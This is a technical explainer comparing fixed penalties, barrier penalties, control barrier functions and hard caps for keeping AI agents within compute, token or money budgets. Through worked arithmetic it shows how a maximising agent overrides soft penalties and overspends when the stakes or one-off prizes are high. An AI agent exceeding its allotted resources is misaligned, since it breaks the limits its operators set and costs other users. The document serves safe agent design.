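# Barrier penalties and control barrier functions for keeping AI agents away from resource limits

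## Resource budgets, penalties and why a fixed penalty fails at high stakes

Barrier penalties and control barrier functions are two techniques for keeping an AI agent from exhausting a limited resource, such as computing time, money, electricity or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). An agent is a program that chooses a series of actions. Today it is usually a language model that calls tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. Its designer gives it an objective, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and the agent picks the actions it expects to make that number largest. Real agents do this only roughly, but a strict maximiser is still the right case to plan for, because a weakness in the objective matters more the better the agent is at maximising.

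The budget, B, is the amount of the resource that the agent may use in one run, and a meter tracks consumption. Either a penalty or a hard cap can limit that consumption. A penalty is a term in the agent's objective that reduces the task value by an amount that depends on the meter reading, so the agent trades one against the other. A hard cap is enforced outside the objective by a separate program, which monitors the meter and stops the run at the cap, however much the agent would gain by continuing.

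Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of budget overruns from 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone checks. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the count can't be used to estimate how common they are. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a reason to keep using more resources. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, imagines an agent that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, so it uses more energy if doing so slightly improves its chance.

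### A hundred GPU-hours

Suppose an agent has a budget of B = 100 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The cluster doesn't enforce this budget, so the agent can use up to 150 GPU-hours. Each additional GPU-hour adds s units of task value, where s represents the stakes. With no penalty, the agent uses all 150 GPU-hours whenever s is above zero.

No fixed penalty of λ per hour can make the agent stop at its budget of 100 hours, or at 90. With the penalty, running for x hours scores (s − λ)x, which is linear in x and does not depend on the budget. The agent therefore uses nothing if s is below λ and everything it can reach if s is above λ.

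A different fix is to leave the hours free and charge a lump sum P for exceeding the budget. The extra 50 hours are worth 50s, so the agent goes over whenever 50s is more than P. Once it has accepted the charge, every additional hour is free again, and it takes all 50. Below that point it uses the full 100 hours and stops with nothing in reserve. With a price of 10 and a charge of 1,000, the two schemes come out like this:

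| Stakes s | Price of 10 per hour | Charge of 1,000 for passing 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 hours used | 100 hours used |
| 11 | 150 hours used | 100 hours used |
| 25 | 150 hours used | 150 hours used |

The 150s are overrides, where the task value exceeds the penalty and the agent spends into or past the reserve it was supposed to keep. Combining the two schemes only changes the point at which the agent goes over, which is now when 50(s − 10) exceeds 1,000, or s is above 30.

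Some of this abruptness comes from assuming that every hour is worth the same. If the first hour is instead worth s, and the value of later hours falls linearly to zero at hour 200, then an agent facing a penalty of 10 per hour does best to stop after 200(1 − 10/s) hours. That is about 33 hours for s = 12, 100 for s = 20 and 150 for s = 40. The stopping point no longer jumps, but it still moves past the budget as the stakes rise. A designer who knew s in advance could set the penalty to match. This is harder when an agent's tasks vary widely in value, or when the agent may badly overestimate their value.

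AI safety researchers had the same problem with penalties for side effects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives an agent a task utility minus a weight times its impact on the world, and proposes capping the task utility so that a large gain cannot outweigh a large penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that the agent does nothing if the weight is too high, and may cause the impact the penalty was meant to prevent if the weight is too low. If a run's total value can never exceed 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 for exceeding the budget is enough to deter the agent, at least when it can predict its resource use. This works only if the bound on value actually holds, and the agent will still use every hour up to the limit.

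### Why not just use a hard cap?

A hard cap works at any value of s, so a designer could use one instead of a penalty. Commercial services already offer both a cap and something softer. *Task budgets*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes a running countdown of tokens that the model can see and use to pace itself, and calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting cuts off each response at a fixed length. The countdown isn't strictly a penalty, since it only supplies information, and any tendency to stay within the budget has to come from how Anthropic trained the model.

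In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave a web research agent a spending limit of $0.10, and the platform stopped it at $0.12. The platform checks the total only between requests to the model, so a request that exceeds the limit still runs to completion. The session then pauses with its files and conversation intact. When Avilla raised the limit to $5, the agent resumed and finished the job for $1.83.

The cap worked, but the agent had made 11 tool calls when the money ran out and had not yet written anything to the user. Its instructions gave it no reason to economise, so it kept spending until it hit the limit. Some reward schemes make this problem worse. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) describes a family of methods that end the episode when the agent breaks its budget but let it keep the reward it has earned so far, which gives it an incentive to take the action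 that breaks the budget.

Telling the agent its limit is not enough either. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language models a stated budget of 36 steps on AppWorld. In this benchmark, agents carry out requests by writing code over several turns. Before any budget training, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within the budget and the smaller one 19%. With budgets in tokens, the larger model stayed within budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training with penalties for exceeding the budget improved results considerably. The penalties they compared include two that closely resemble those above: a fixed score of −1 for any run that exceeds the budget, and a penalty that grows in proportion to use.

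Every task in those experiments gives a reward of either 0 or 1, so no task is worth fifty times as much as another. The experiments therefore don't test the condition under which the arithmetic predicts an override, and they aren't evidence that fixed penalties work at high stakes.

### Limits on average and limits in every run

The standard mathematical model for an agent with a budget is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for which state follows which action, and a reward for each step. So far this is an ordinary Markov decision process. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on total cost. In the usual form, the agent looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that solves

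maximise E[r(1) + … + r(T)] subject to E[c(1) + … + c(T)] ≤ B,

where r(t) and c(t) are the reward and cost at step t, T is the last step, and E stands for the average over all the ways a run could go.

Because the constraint applies to the average, an agent that uses 50 GPU-hours in one run and 150 in the next still satisfies a limit of 100. An agent that maximises value will therefore exceed the budget on the runs where the stakes are highest. Suppose half the runs have s = 1 and half have s = 30. Spending 100 hours on each run yields 3,100 units of value per pair, while spending 50 on the low-stakes run and 150 on the high-stakes run yields 4,550. Lamb and colleagues warn that the same problem arises when one agent trains on many budgets with a single pooled limit, since it can break the tight budgets and make up for it on the generous ones.

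The alternative is a limit that holds in every run. McMahan and Zhu call this an anytime constraint, and require total cost to stay at or below B at every step with probability 1. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) lists weaker limits that fall in between, on the probability of exceeding the budget and on the average excess across all runs. For the pair of runs at 50 and 150 hours, that probability is 50% and the average excess is 25 hours.

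Converting one kind of limit into another is difficult. McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy that is optimal under a limit on average use, or on the probability of going over, can violate an every-run limit by an arbitrarily large amount. Shrinking the budget to compensate can lose an arbitrarily large amount of value. The every-run problem is also harder to solve exactly. Deciding which jobs to fit into 100 hours is the knapsack problem, a classic hard problem in computer science. The best achievable value can also jump when the budget changes slightly, because an agent with 99 hours gets nothing from a job that needs 100.

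A fixed penalty doesn't reliably enforce even a limit on average consumption. The usual way to solve a CMDP is to penalize each unit of consumption at a rate λ and adjust λ until the agent's average consumption meets the limit. In the running example, with the same s in every run, the right rate is λ = s. But at that rate the penalty for each hour exactly cancels its benefit, so the agent is indifferent between using 0, 100 and 150 hours. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that the solution to the constrained problem is one of the policies that score best at the right penalty, but there will often be infinitely many others, most of which need not satisfy the constraint.

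*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a corridor between them. From the corridor it can enter either region, and from a region it can stay or go back. Flipping a coin at every choice solves this task perfectly. But if fixed reward weights replace the time requirements, coin-flipping gets the highest score only when all three places are rewarded equally, and then staying in one region forever scores just as well.

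The same all-or-nothing pattern appears during training even when the algorithm keeps adjusting the penalty weight. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. With standard methods, it alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground over a single training run.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

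An agent can respect what is left only if it can see what is left. Write b(t) for the remaining budget before step t. It starts at b(1) = B, and each step reduces it by that step's cost:

b(t+1) = b(t) − c(t).

Adding the remaining budget, b(t), to the state that the agent observes can greatly improve its decisions. Say the agent has two jobs to run on its 100 GPU-hours. The first takes either 40 hours or 90, unpredictably, and the second takes 50. An agent that can't see b must either always run the second job, and sometimes use 140 hours, or never run it, and waste 60 hours whenever the first job is short. An agent that sees b can run the second job only when b is at least 50. McMahan and Zhu show that the loss from ignoring how much of the budget has been used can be arbitrarily large, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. They also show that once the amount used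 is in the state, and the agent may choose only actions that cannot break the budget, the problem of staying within budget on every run becomes an ordinary one that standard learning methods can handle.

Several research groups also track the remaining budget. *Saute RL* (2022) tracks the remaining safety budget as a variable and enforces it at every step. The initial budget is only the starting value of that variable, so a single trained agent can work with many budgets. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the set of actions that count as safe depends on how much budget remains. Lamb and colleagues write the total and remaining budget into the text the model reads at every turn. Most of their training methods let the remaining budget b go below zero, so that the agent can overspend and learn from the result.

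To pace itself, an agent must know its remaining budget and estimate how much the rest of the task will take. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to predict, at each step, upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at predicting the remaining budget needed, with a correlation of about 0.35.

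Under a fixed penalty, though, the extra variable b does not restrain the agent, because the next hour is worth s − λ whether 60 hours remain or the agent is already 30 hours over. For b to restrain the agent, the penalty has to depend on it.

### Why leave anything unspent

So far the aim has been compliance, meaning that the agent consumes at most B. For practical reasons, designers often also want the margin m, the budget left unspent when the agent stops, to be comfortably above zero.

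An agent's meter can be wrong. Khan notes that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens, which the usual limit on output length does not cap, so an estimate made before the call can be well below the invoice. According to Anthropic, a developer's own token count may also differ from the countdown the model sees. If an agent's meter reads 3% low, it shows 97 GPU-hours when the agent has used 100.

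Stopping also uses some of the budget. Lamb and colleagues point out that in AppWorld, even the action that declares a task finished counts against it. An agent on a cluster has to save its work and write up what it found. If it reaches hour 100 with its results still in memory, it has stayed within the budget but loses those results. If saving takes 2 hours, the agent with the slow meter should start wrapping up when the meter reads about 95.

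Whatever one agent leaves unused is also available to other users. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists fair distribution among users as one purpose of its limits. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* explains that Claude's work in a company's chat channels draws on a balance belonging to the whole organisation.

None of these needs shrinks as the stakes rise. The meter is no more accurate, and saving takes no less time, when each hour is worth 25 units instead of 5. The margin does forgo more value, since leaving 5 hours unspent at s = 25 gives up 125 units. A designer might reasonably decide that some tasks justify spending the reserve, but should make that decision deliberately rather than leave it to whatever value the agent attaches to the task.

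### Three remedies and their origins

A convex penalty increases by more with each unit of the resource the agent uses, but it stays finite at the limit. A barrier penalty, such as minus the logarithm of the margin (the amount left before the limit), grows without bound as the margin approaches zero. A control barrier function (CBF) restricts how much of the margin each step may use, without changing the objective.

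The barrier penalty comes from numerical optimisation. *KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) traces barrier methods, also known as interior-point methods, to work by Dikin and by Fiacco and McCormick in 1967. These methods solve a problem with limits by adding a term that grows without bound at the edge of the permitted region, which keeps the search inside. The barrier strength, μ, multiplies this term. An optimiser shrinks μ in stages because the best answer often lies right at the limit, and the barrier is needed only to keep the search inside the region on the way there. A designer who wants an agent to keep a margin from the limit instead holds μ well above zero.

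CBFs have a separate origin in the theory of dynamical systems. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces them to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The theorem can be stated using a function h that is positive inside the permitted region and zero on its edge. Under mild conditions, a system that starts inside the region stays inside exactly when h is never decreasing at the edge. For a budget, h can be the remaining hours, b. The condition then forbids spending once b reaches zero, but it doesn't restrict an agent with one hour left. In the 2000s, researchers who wanted to prove systems safe developed "barrier certificates", borrowing the word "barrier" from optimisation. The modern CBF followed in the 2010s and extended Nagumo's condition from the edge to the whole region, so that it applies even while plenty of the budget is left.

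The first modern CBFs used functions that grow without bound at the limit, much as a barrier penalty does. Ames and colleagues explain that engineers now usually prefer an h that passes smoothly through zero, because it is still defined past the limit. This matters for an agent whose meter can be wrong. At 103 GPU-hours, h is −3, while the logarithm of the margin is undefined.

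## Choosing a penalty shape: where the agent stops as the stakes rise

If every hour adds the same penalty, the agent uses either nothing or everything it can reach. Under a convex or barrier penalty, each hour adds more than the one before, so the agent works until the penalty added by the next hour equals what that hour is worth.

Write x for the hours used and P(x) for the total penalty. The agent maximises

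s·x − P(x),

so it stops where s = P′(x), the slope of the penalty at x. If the slope keeps rising, there is at most one such point. Assume for now that the agent knows exactly what each hour costs and what it is worth.

### Four penalties that agree at s = 1

Suppose a designer wants the agent to leave a margin of 10 hours when s = 1. At least four common shapes can do that. With m = 100 − x for the margin, they are:

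- A quadratic penalty, 0.05(x − 80)² above 80 hours and zero below. Its slope is 0.1(x − 80), so the agent stops with m = 20 − 10s.
- An exponential penalty, 2·exp(0.5(x − 90)). Its slope is exp(0.5(x − 90)), which gives m = 10 − 2 ln s.
- A log barrier, −μ ln(m/100), with barrier strength μ = 10. Its slope is μ/m, which gives m = μ/s.
- An inverse barrier, μ/m, with μ = 100. Its slope is μ/m², which gives m = √(μ/s).

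The quadratic and exponential penalties are convex and still finite at 100 hours, while the log and inverse barriers go to infinity there. Both barriers are older than the 1967 work on interior-point methods. The textbook *Parallel Optimization* (2026) credits the log barrier to Frisch in 1955 and the inverse barrier to Carroll in 1961. Dividing m by 100 inside the logarithm makes the penalty zero at the start of the run and doesn't change where the agent stops.

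Raising s pulls the four apart. The table gives the hours left when the agent stops, and a minus sign means hours over budget.

| Stakes s | Quadratic | Exponential | Log barrier | Inverse barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 14.6 | 100 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.6 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | −50 | 5.4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | −50 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −50 | −3.8 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

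The quadratic penalty is barely better than a fixed price. Under it, the agent reaches the limit at s = 2 and takes all 150 hours by s = 7. *Parallel Optimization* would class it as an exterior penalty, which is zero inside the permitted region and positive outside it. Here, that region ends at 80 hours. Zeng and Zhang (2018) point out in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* that the best point under an exterior penalty often breaks the limit and returns to it only as the penalty grows very strong. If this quadratic began at 100 hours instead of 80, the agent would go over budget at any stakes above zero. Starting it at 80 lets the agent overshoot by up to 20 hours without going over budget.

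The exponential penalty does much better. The agent reaches the limit at about s = 148, and beyond that the overrun grows slowly, because each tenfold rise in the stakes moves the stopping point by only 4.6 hours. At s = 1,000 the agent is 3.8 hours over the limit.

The agent never crosses the limit under either barrier. But it leaves more hours unspent under the finite exponential penalty than under the log barrier at stakes between 1 and about 143, and more than under the inverse barrier up to about 87. A designer who wants to keep a usable reserve, and is confident that no hour will ever be worth more than 80 units, would do better with the exponential penalty. The reason to use a barrier is that stakes may rise higher than anyone planned for.

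The log barrier also prevents work when stakes are low. At s = 0.1 the agent does no work, because even the first hour adds 0.1 to the penalty, while the quadratic penalty lets it use 81 hours. Whether this matters depends on how much of the agent's work is routine and low-stakes, and for many agents most of it is.

If the inverse barrier formula is coded as written, it rewards the agent for exceeding the limit. At 103 hours, m is −3 and μ/m is about −33, so subtracting the penalty adds 33 to the agent's score. For an agent with 1 hour left, taking a 2-hour job would turn a penalty of 100 into a bonus of 100, a gain of 200 units. The mathematical definition of a barrier covers only points inside the limit, so the code needs a separate line that makes the penalty infinite at or past the limit.

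### No barrier keeps a fixed distance

The shrinking margins in the table are a weakness of any penalty that is finite at every point short of the limit, and the proof is short.

Take such a penalty, never negative, and pick any distance d. Compare stopping with d/2 hours left against stopping anywhere with d hours or more left. Going further gives the agent at least d/2 extra hours, worth at least s·d/2. The extra penalty is at most P(100 − d/2), which is some finite number. So once

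s > 2·P(100 − d/2)/d,

going further is the better choice, and the agent ends up closer to the limit than d. Nothing here requires the penalty to be smooth or convex. The threshold is crude (for the log barrier and d = 1 it comes to 106, when any s above 10 is already enough), but it always exists. A barrier penalty therefore guarantees no crossing, and it guarantees no particular distance.

The same conclusion follows from a standard theorem about barriers. Dividing an objective by a positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so an agent with stakes s and barrier strength μ stops exactly where an agent with stakes 1 and strength μ/s would. Raising the stakes therefore has the same effect as weakening the barrier. *Parallel Optimization* proves that as the barrier strength falls to zero, the best points under the barrier converge to the solutions of the original problem, which has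 the limit but no barrier. For an agent that gains from every hour, that solution is to use the whole budget. Numerical optimisation relies on this convergence, but it is a problem for a designer who wants the agent to leave a reserve.

Zeng and Zhang give a one-variable example in which the goal is to make x as small as possible while keeping it between 1 and 2, with a log barrier at each end. The best point is 0.38 above the lower limit when μ = 1, 0.09 above when μ = 0.1, and 0.01 above when μ = 0.01. They add that the best point gets harder to find as μ falls, because the barrier affects only a thin layer next to the limit. By the scaling argument, an agent at high stakes is in the same situation.

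The second part of the theorem is that the penalty at the stopping point, weighted by the falling strength, also goes to zero. In the running example, the log barrier penalty is 23 units at s = 1, against a task value of 90 units. At s = 1,000, it is 92 units against nearly 100,000. The penalty itself has grown, but as a share of the task value it has fallen from about a quarter to about 0.1%.

Under the log barrier, the agent leaves μ/s hours unused, each worth s, so stopping early gives up μ units of task value whatever the stakes. Here μ is 10, which amounts to ten hours at s = 1 or 36 seconds at s = 1,000. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, prove a general version for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They add log barriers to the objective of a constrained Markov decision process and show that the loss compared with the best policy within the limits is at most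 the barrier strength times the number of limits. They present this as a performance guarantee, but it also caps how much task value the barrier can make the agent sacrifice for its reserve. To keep 10 hours at s = 1,000, the agent would have to give up 10,000 units.

The barrier in Liu and colleagues' method also takes a policy's average cost as its input rather than the cost measured in a single run, so even the guarantee that the agent won't cross the limit applies only to the average.

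### Steeper barriers and moving the wall

A steeper barrier slows the loss of margin. The log barrier's slope is 10/m and the inverse barrier's is (10/m)², so they belong to a family with slope (10/m)ⁿ, under which the agent stops with

m = 10/s^(1/n).

With n = 10, the agent stops with 5 hours left at s = 1,000 and 2.5 hours left at s = 1,000,000. Those margins may be plenty in practice. As n grows further, the slope becomes almost zero when more than 10 hours remain and enormous when fewer do, so in the limit the penalty becomes a hard limit at 90 hours.

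This suggests the direct solution, which is to move the wall. To hold a distance d at all stakes, the penalty must become infinite at B − d instead of at B. For the log barrier, that means replacing m by m − d, and the agent then stops with

m = d + μ/s.

The earlier allowance for a meter that reads 3% low and a final save that takes 2 hours came to about 5 hours, so we set d = 5. With μ = 5, the agent leaves 10 hours at s = 1, as before. At s = 10 it leaves 5.5 hours, and at s = 1,000 it leaves 5.005 hours.

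The drawback is that the agent can never use the last 5 hours, however good the reason. It gives up s·d + μ units of task value compared with using the whole budget. That is 10 units at s = 1, the same as under the unshifted barrier, but 5,005 units at s = 1,000, where the unshifted barrier gave up 10. Any method that keeps those 5 hours unspent will lose 5,000 units at s = 1,000, because each hour is worth 1,000 units.

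With the wall at 95 hours, an infinite penalty that applies only past that point would keep the same margin without a curve, and the agent would stop at exactly 95 whenever s is above zero. The barrier's curve adds a larger reserve at low stakes, where the agent loses little by giving up hours, and it gives a learning agent some warning before it reaches the wall. If neither benefit matters, the simple penalty is preferable because it is easier to understand.

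Scaling μ in proportion to s would also keep the margin constant, but the designer would have to know the stakes before the run starts.

### One-off prizes

So far the agent has gained a little more from each hour, but many tasks don't reward work gradually. A training run may be worth nothing until it finishes, and in the AppWorld experiments by Lamb and colleagues each run scored either 1 or 0. Suppose the agent has 10 hours left and can earn a single reward only by continuing until almost none remain. Its decision then depends on the total rise in the penalty over those hours, rather than on the slope at any one point.

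The table shows that rise for each of the four penalties, starting from 10 hours left.

| Where the prize lies | Quadratic | Exponential | Log barrier | Inverse barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour left | 13 | 178 | 23 | 90 |
| 1 minute left | 15 | 292 | 64 | 5,990 |
| A millionth of an hour left | 15 | 295 | 161 | About 100 million |
| 1 hour over budget | 17 | 487 | Infinite | Infinite |

The agent goes for the prize if it is worth more than the figure in the table. (The extra hours are themselves worth something, about 10 units in total at s = 1, so the smallest prize that works is a little lower.)

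Both barriers go to infinity at the limit, but at a margin of a millionth of an hour, the inverse barrier is more than 600,000 times as large as the log barrier. The log barrier rises by only 23 units each time the margin shrinks to a tenth of its previous size. Under this barrier, a prize of 161 units, less than twice what the agent earns from an ordinary run at s = 1, is enough to bring the agent within 4 milliseconds of the limit. The inverse barrier grows tenfold for the same reduction in margin, so it soon exceeds any realistic prize.

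The exponential penalty is finite, but it deters the agent from pursuing this kind of prize better than the log barrier does. The exponential penalty for reaching the limit is 295 units. The log barrier reaches that level only when the margin is about six billionths of a second, which is too small for real meters to measure. If a cluster bills by the minute, the smallest nonzero margin is one minute, and the log barrier's penalty for getting there is 64 units. In effect, the log barrier is a modest finite penalty that jumps to infinity at the limit.

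That last step is still worthwhile, because the exponential penalty will not stop an agent from going an hour past the budget for a prize of more than 487 units, whereas a barrier will stop it however large the prize is.

A penalty's slope can also grow without bound at the limit while the penalty itself stays finite. *An affine scaling method using a class of differential barrier functions* (Barbara, 2017) describes penalties that can behave this way, such as minus the square root of the margin. With a strength of 6.32, chosen to leave 10 hours at s = 1, the agent stops with 10/s² hours left, so no value per hour makes it use up everything. But going from 10 hours to none adds only 20 units of penalty in total, so the agent will use up the budget for any larger prize placed exactly at the limit. Barbara designed these penalties for optimisation algorithms, where they work well, but they'd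 be a poor choice for a budget.

For any candidate shape, a designer should therefore compare the penalty's slope near the limit with the most an hour could be worth. The designer should also compare the penalty's total rise, up to the smallest margin the meter can register, with the largest prize.

### When the task value levels off

Real tasks usually have diminishing returns, which widen the margin but don't stop it from shrinking as the stakes rise. In the earlier case where the first hour is worth s and the value of later hours falls steadily to zero at hour 200, hour 100 is worth s/2. Under the log barrier with μ = 10, the agent leaves 17 hours unused at s = 1, 2 hours at s = 10 and 0.02 hours at s = 1,000. At high stakes, the margin is double that in the first table because the hours near the limit are worth half as much, but it shrinks at the same rate.

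Diminishing returns solve the problem only if additional hours stop adding value before the agent reaches its budget. If an additional hour is worth nothing after hour 80, the agent stops by hour 80 however high the stakes are, even without a penalty.

The smallest possible margin depends on the most that any hour near the limit can be worth. In *Dynamic Optimization with Convergence Guarantees*, Neuenhofen and Kerrigan (2018) prove this for a much larger class of problems, in which a computer plans a path over time subject to limits. If the objective can never change by more than L per unit, a log barrier of strength τ keeps the best path at least τ/L away from the limit. They prove it by considering the worst case, in which the objective changes at the full rate L all the way to the limit. The running example is that worst case because every hour is worth the same amount, so m = μ/s is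 the smallest margin for any task whose hours are worth at most s each.

Their result does allow a fixed distance from the limit, provided that the value of an hour is bounded. If a designer can guarantee that no hour is ever worth more than 1,000 units, then μ = 10 keeps the agent at least 0.01 hours from the limit. The guarantee holds only if the bound does, and a one-off prize breaks the bound because it delivers a lot of value in a moment.

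A bound on the *total* value of a run also covers prizes, because an agent will never accept a penalty larger than everything it could earn. Suppose no run can be worth more than 1,000 units. Under the inverse barrier, the penalty added since the start of the run reaches 1,000 when 0.1 hours remain, so the agent always keeps at least 6 minutes. Under the log barrier, the guaranteed margin is 100·e^(−100) hours, or about 10^(−42), which is effectively zero. Under the exponential penalty, the agent could end up 2.4 hours over the limit.

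Reinforcement learning for language models often bounds both the reward and the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training such models, includes a penalty for long answers that starts some way before the maximum length and increases up to it. The gradual increase is meant to avoid a flat punishment for answers that hit the maximum, which could penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to train a model that writes database queries. The penalty is zero up to 6,000 tokens, rises in a straight line to 0.5 at 8,000 tokens, and stays there. Each token between 6,000 and 8,000 therefore adds 0.00025 to the penalty, and each token after that adds nothing. This amounts to a fixed price followed by a lump-sum charge, the two schemes that failed at high stakes.

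With bounded rewards, we can calculate exactly when an agent should exceed its budget. *DAPO* scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, and its length penalty never exceeds 1. A correct answer with the full penalty therefore scores 0, which still beats a short wrong answer. Lamb and colleagues adapted this penalty to budgets in any unit, with the ramp beginning at the budget itself. They kept the same ratio between the value of success and the full penalty, so success is worth 1 and the full penalty is 0.5. An agent that has used its whole budget should continue if doing so raises its chance of success by more than the added penalty. A tenth of the way along the ramp, the penalty is 0.05, so a gain of 6 percentage points justifies the overrun.

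That trade is sensible for discouraging rambling answers, because a correct answer is worth some extra tokens. The same design would be wrong for a reserve that must not run out.

### Relaxed barriers

A true barrier gives no usable number at or past the limit, which causes problems in practice. *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (Feller and Ebenbauer, 2015) considers controllers that repeatedly plan a few steps ahead and then act. With a true barrier, a single bad sensor reading can make the system appear to be outside the permitted region. The planning problem then has no solution, and the controller can fail completely.

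Their remedy keeps the logarithm while the margin is above a small threshold δ and replaces it below δ by a curve that is finite everywhere. They discuss two such curves. The quadratic one is

½[((m − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − ln δ,

and the exponential one is

exp(1 − m/δ) − 1 − ln δ.

Both match the logarithm's value and slope at m = δ, and μ still multiplies the whole penalty. As δ shrinks to zero, the relaxed barrier converges to the ordinary one at every point inside the resource limit.

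Relaxing the barrier makes override possible again, because the slope at the limit is now finite, at 2μ/δ for the quadratic curve and about 2.7μ/δ for the exponential one. With μ = 10 and δ = 1 hour, the agent still stops exactly where it did under the log barrier for s up to 10. With the quadratic curve, it reaches the limit at s = 20 and is 8 hours over at s = 100. With the exponential curve, it reaches the limit at s = 27 and is 1.3 hours over at s = 100 and 3.6 hours over at s = 1,000. The plain exponential penalty from the first table kept the agent from reaching the limit until s = 148, so a method isn't necessarily stronger because it is called a barrier.

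Feller and Ebenbauer acknowledge that the guarantee is lost in general, but they show how to recover part of it. If the lowest total cost the controller can achieve from its starting point is below the barrier penalty at the edge, its path cannot touch the edge. This condition holds for any bounded set of starting points strictly inside the limits once δ is small enough. For the budget, the matching condition is that the agent's gain from reaching the limit cannot exceed the penalty for reaching it.

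A small δ works well against a high value per hour but poorly against a large prize. With the quadratic version, cutting δ from 1 hour to 0.01 hours raises the value per hour at which the agent reaches the limit from 20 to 2,000. But the total penalty for going from 10 hours left to none rises only from 38 units to 84, because it depends on the logarithm of δ. To outweigh a prize of 1,000 units by shrinking δ alone, the designer would need a δ of about 10^(−42) hours.

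Robotics researchers now routinely use relaxed barriers, mostly to make training possible. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) uses one so that a robot that has broken a limit can still learn which direction leads back, since the plain logarithm is undefined past the limit. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) uses the quadratic version to train a one-legged robot to flip. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) caps the penalty a robot can receive before a violation at a chosen value below 1. It argues that a penalty that starts only after a violation comes too late, while an unbounded one needs extra mechanisms if the robot begins training outside its limits.

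These are good reasons, and they concern learning. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) likewise uses a relaxed barrier whose slope has a known maximum inside the permitted region. An agent with a budget will start to overspend once an extra hour is worth more to it than that maximum. Designers of a walking robot can set the maximum high enough because the robot's reward for moving forward stays within a known range, but an agent that takes on arbitrary tasks has no such known range of rewards.

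A designer can combine relaxing with moving the wall, so that an override uses up the reserve before it exceeds the real budget. With the wall at 95 hours, μ = 5 and δ = 1, the agent still leaves 10 of the 100 hours unused at s = 1. With the exponential curve, it passes 95 hours at about s = 14 but doesn't pass 100 until about s = 2,000. With the quadratic curve, it passes 95 at s = 10 and 100 at s = 35. Feller and Ebenbauer suggest the exponential curve where large violations would be harmful. In this example, the stakes must be nearly 60 times higher than with the quadratic curve before the agent exceeds the budget.

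The remaining way to guard against both high hourly values and large prizes is to raise μ, which raises all of these thresholds in proportion. But this also discourages ordinary work. Under the original log barrier, with its wall at 100 hours, raising μ from 10 to 100 makes an agent at s = 1 leave all 100 hours unused.

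## Setting the strength: when a finite penalty is enough

Unlike a barrier, a fixed penalty for crossing a line can be very large without discouraging ordinary work, because an agent that stays behind the line never incurs it. If no run can be worth more than 1,000 units, a penalty of 1,001 units for passing hour 95 keeps the last 5 hours unused. Under the same bound, the log barrier guaranteed almost no margin and prevented low-stakes work, so the finite penalty is clearly better in this case.

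*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough for a broad class of problems. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that each action has one predictable outcome, and that an agent which can no longer avoid failure will fail within some maximum time. Under those conditions, there is a finite threshold p* such that, with any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever that is possible and collects as much reward as the best policy that never fails. Larger penalties do no harm, because an agent that avoids failure never incurs them.

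### What the threshold depends on

The proof relies on the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. Some states lie outside the kernel even though the agent has not failed yet. If an agent has 4 GPU-hours left and has just launched a 10-hour job that it cannot cancel, it is still within budget but certain to exceed it. If the agent can stop at any moment, every state still within budget belongs to the kernel.

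When the agent acts in discrete steps, the threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T.

Here γ, a number below 1, is the discount factor, so a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now. T is the longest the agent can last after leaving the kernel, and R is the highest reward per step outside it.

- The first term is the most the agent could collect between leaving the kernel and failing.
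- The second compares the best immediate reward for leaving (r_leave) with the worst for staying (r_stay).
- V_min is the total that the agent can count on earning without ever failing, taken from the worst starting point in the kernel. The more it can earn safely, the smaller the penalty needs to be.
- Dividing by γ^T makes up for the delay, since a penalty T steps away has lost most of its weight if T is large.

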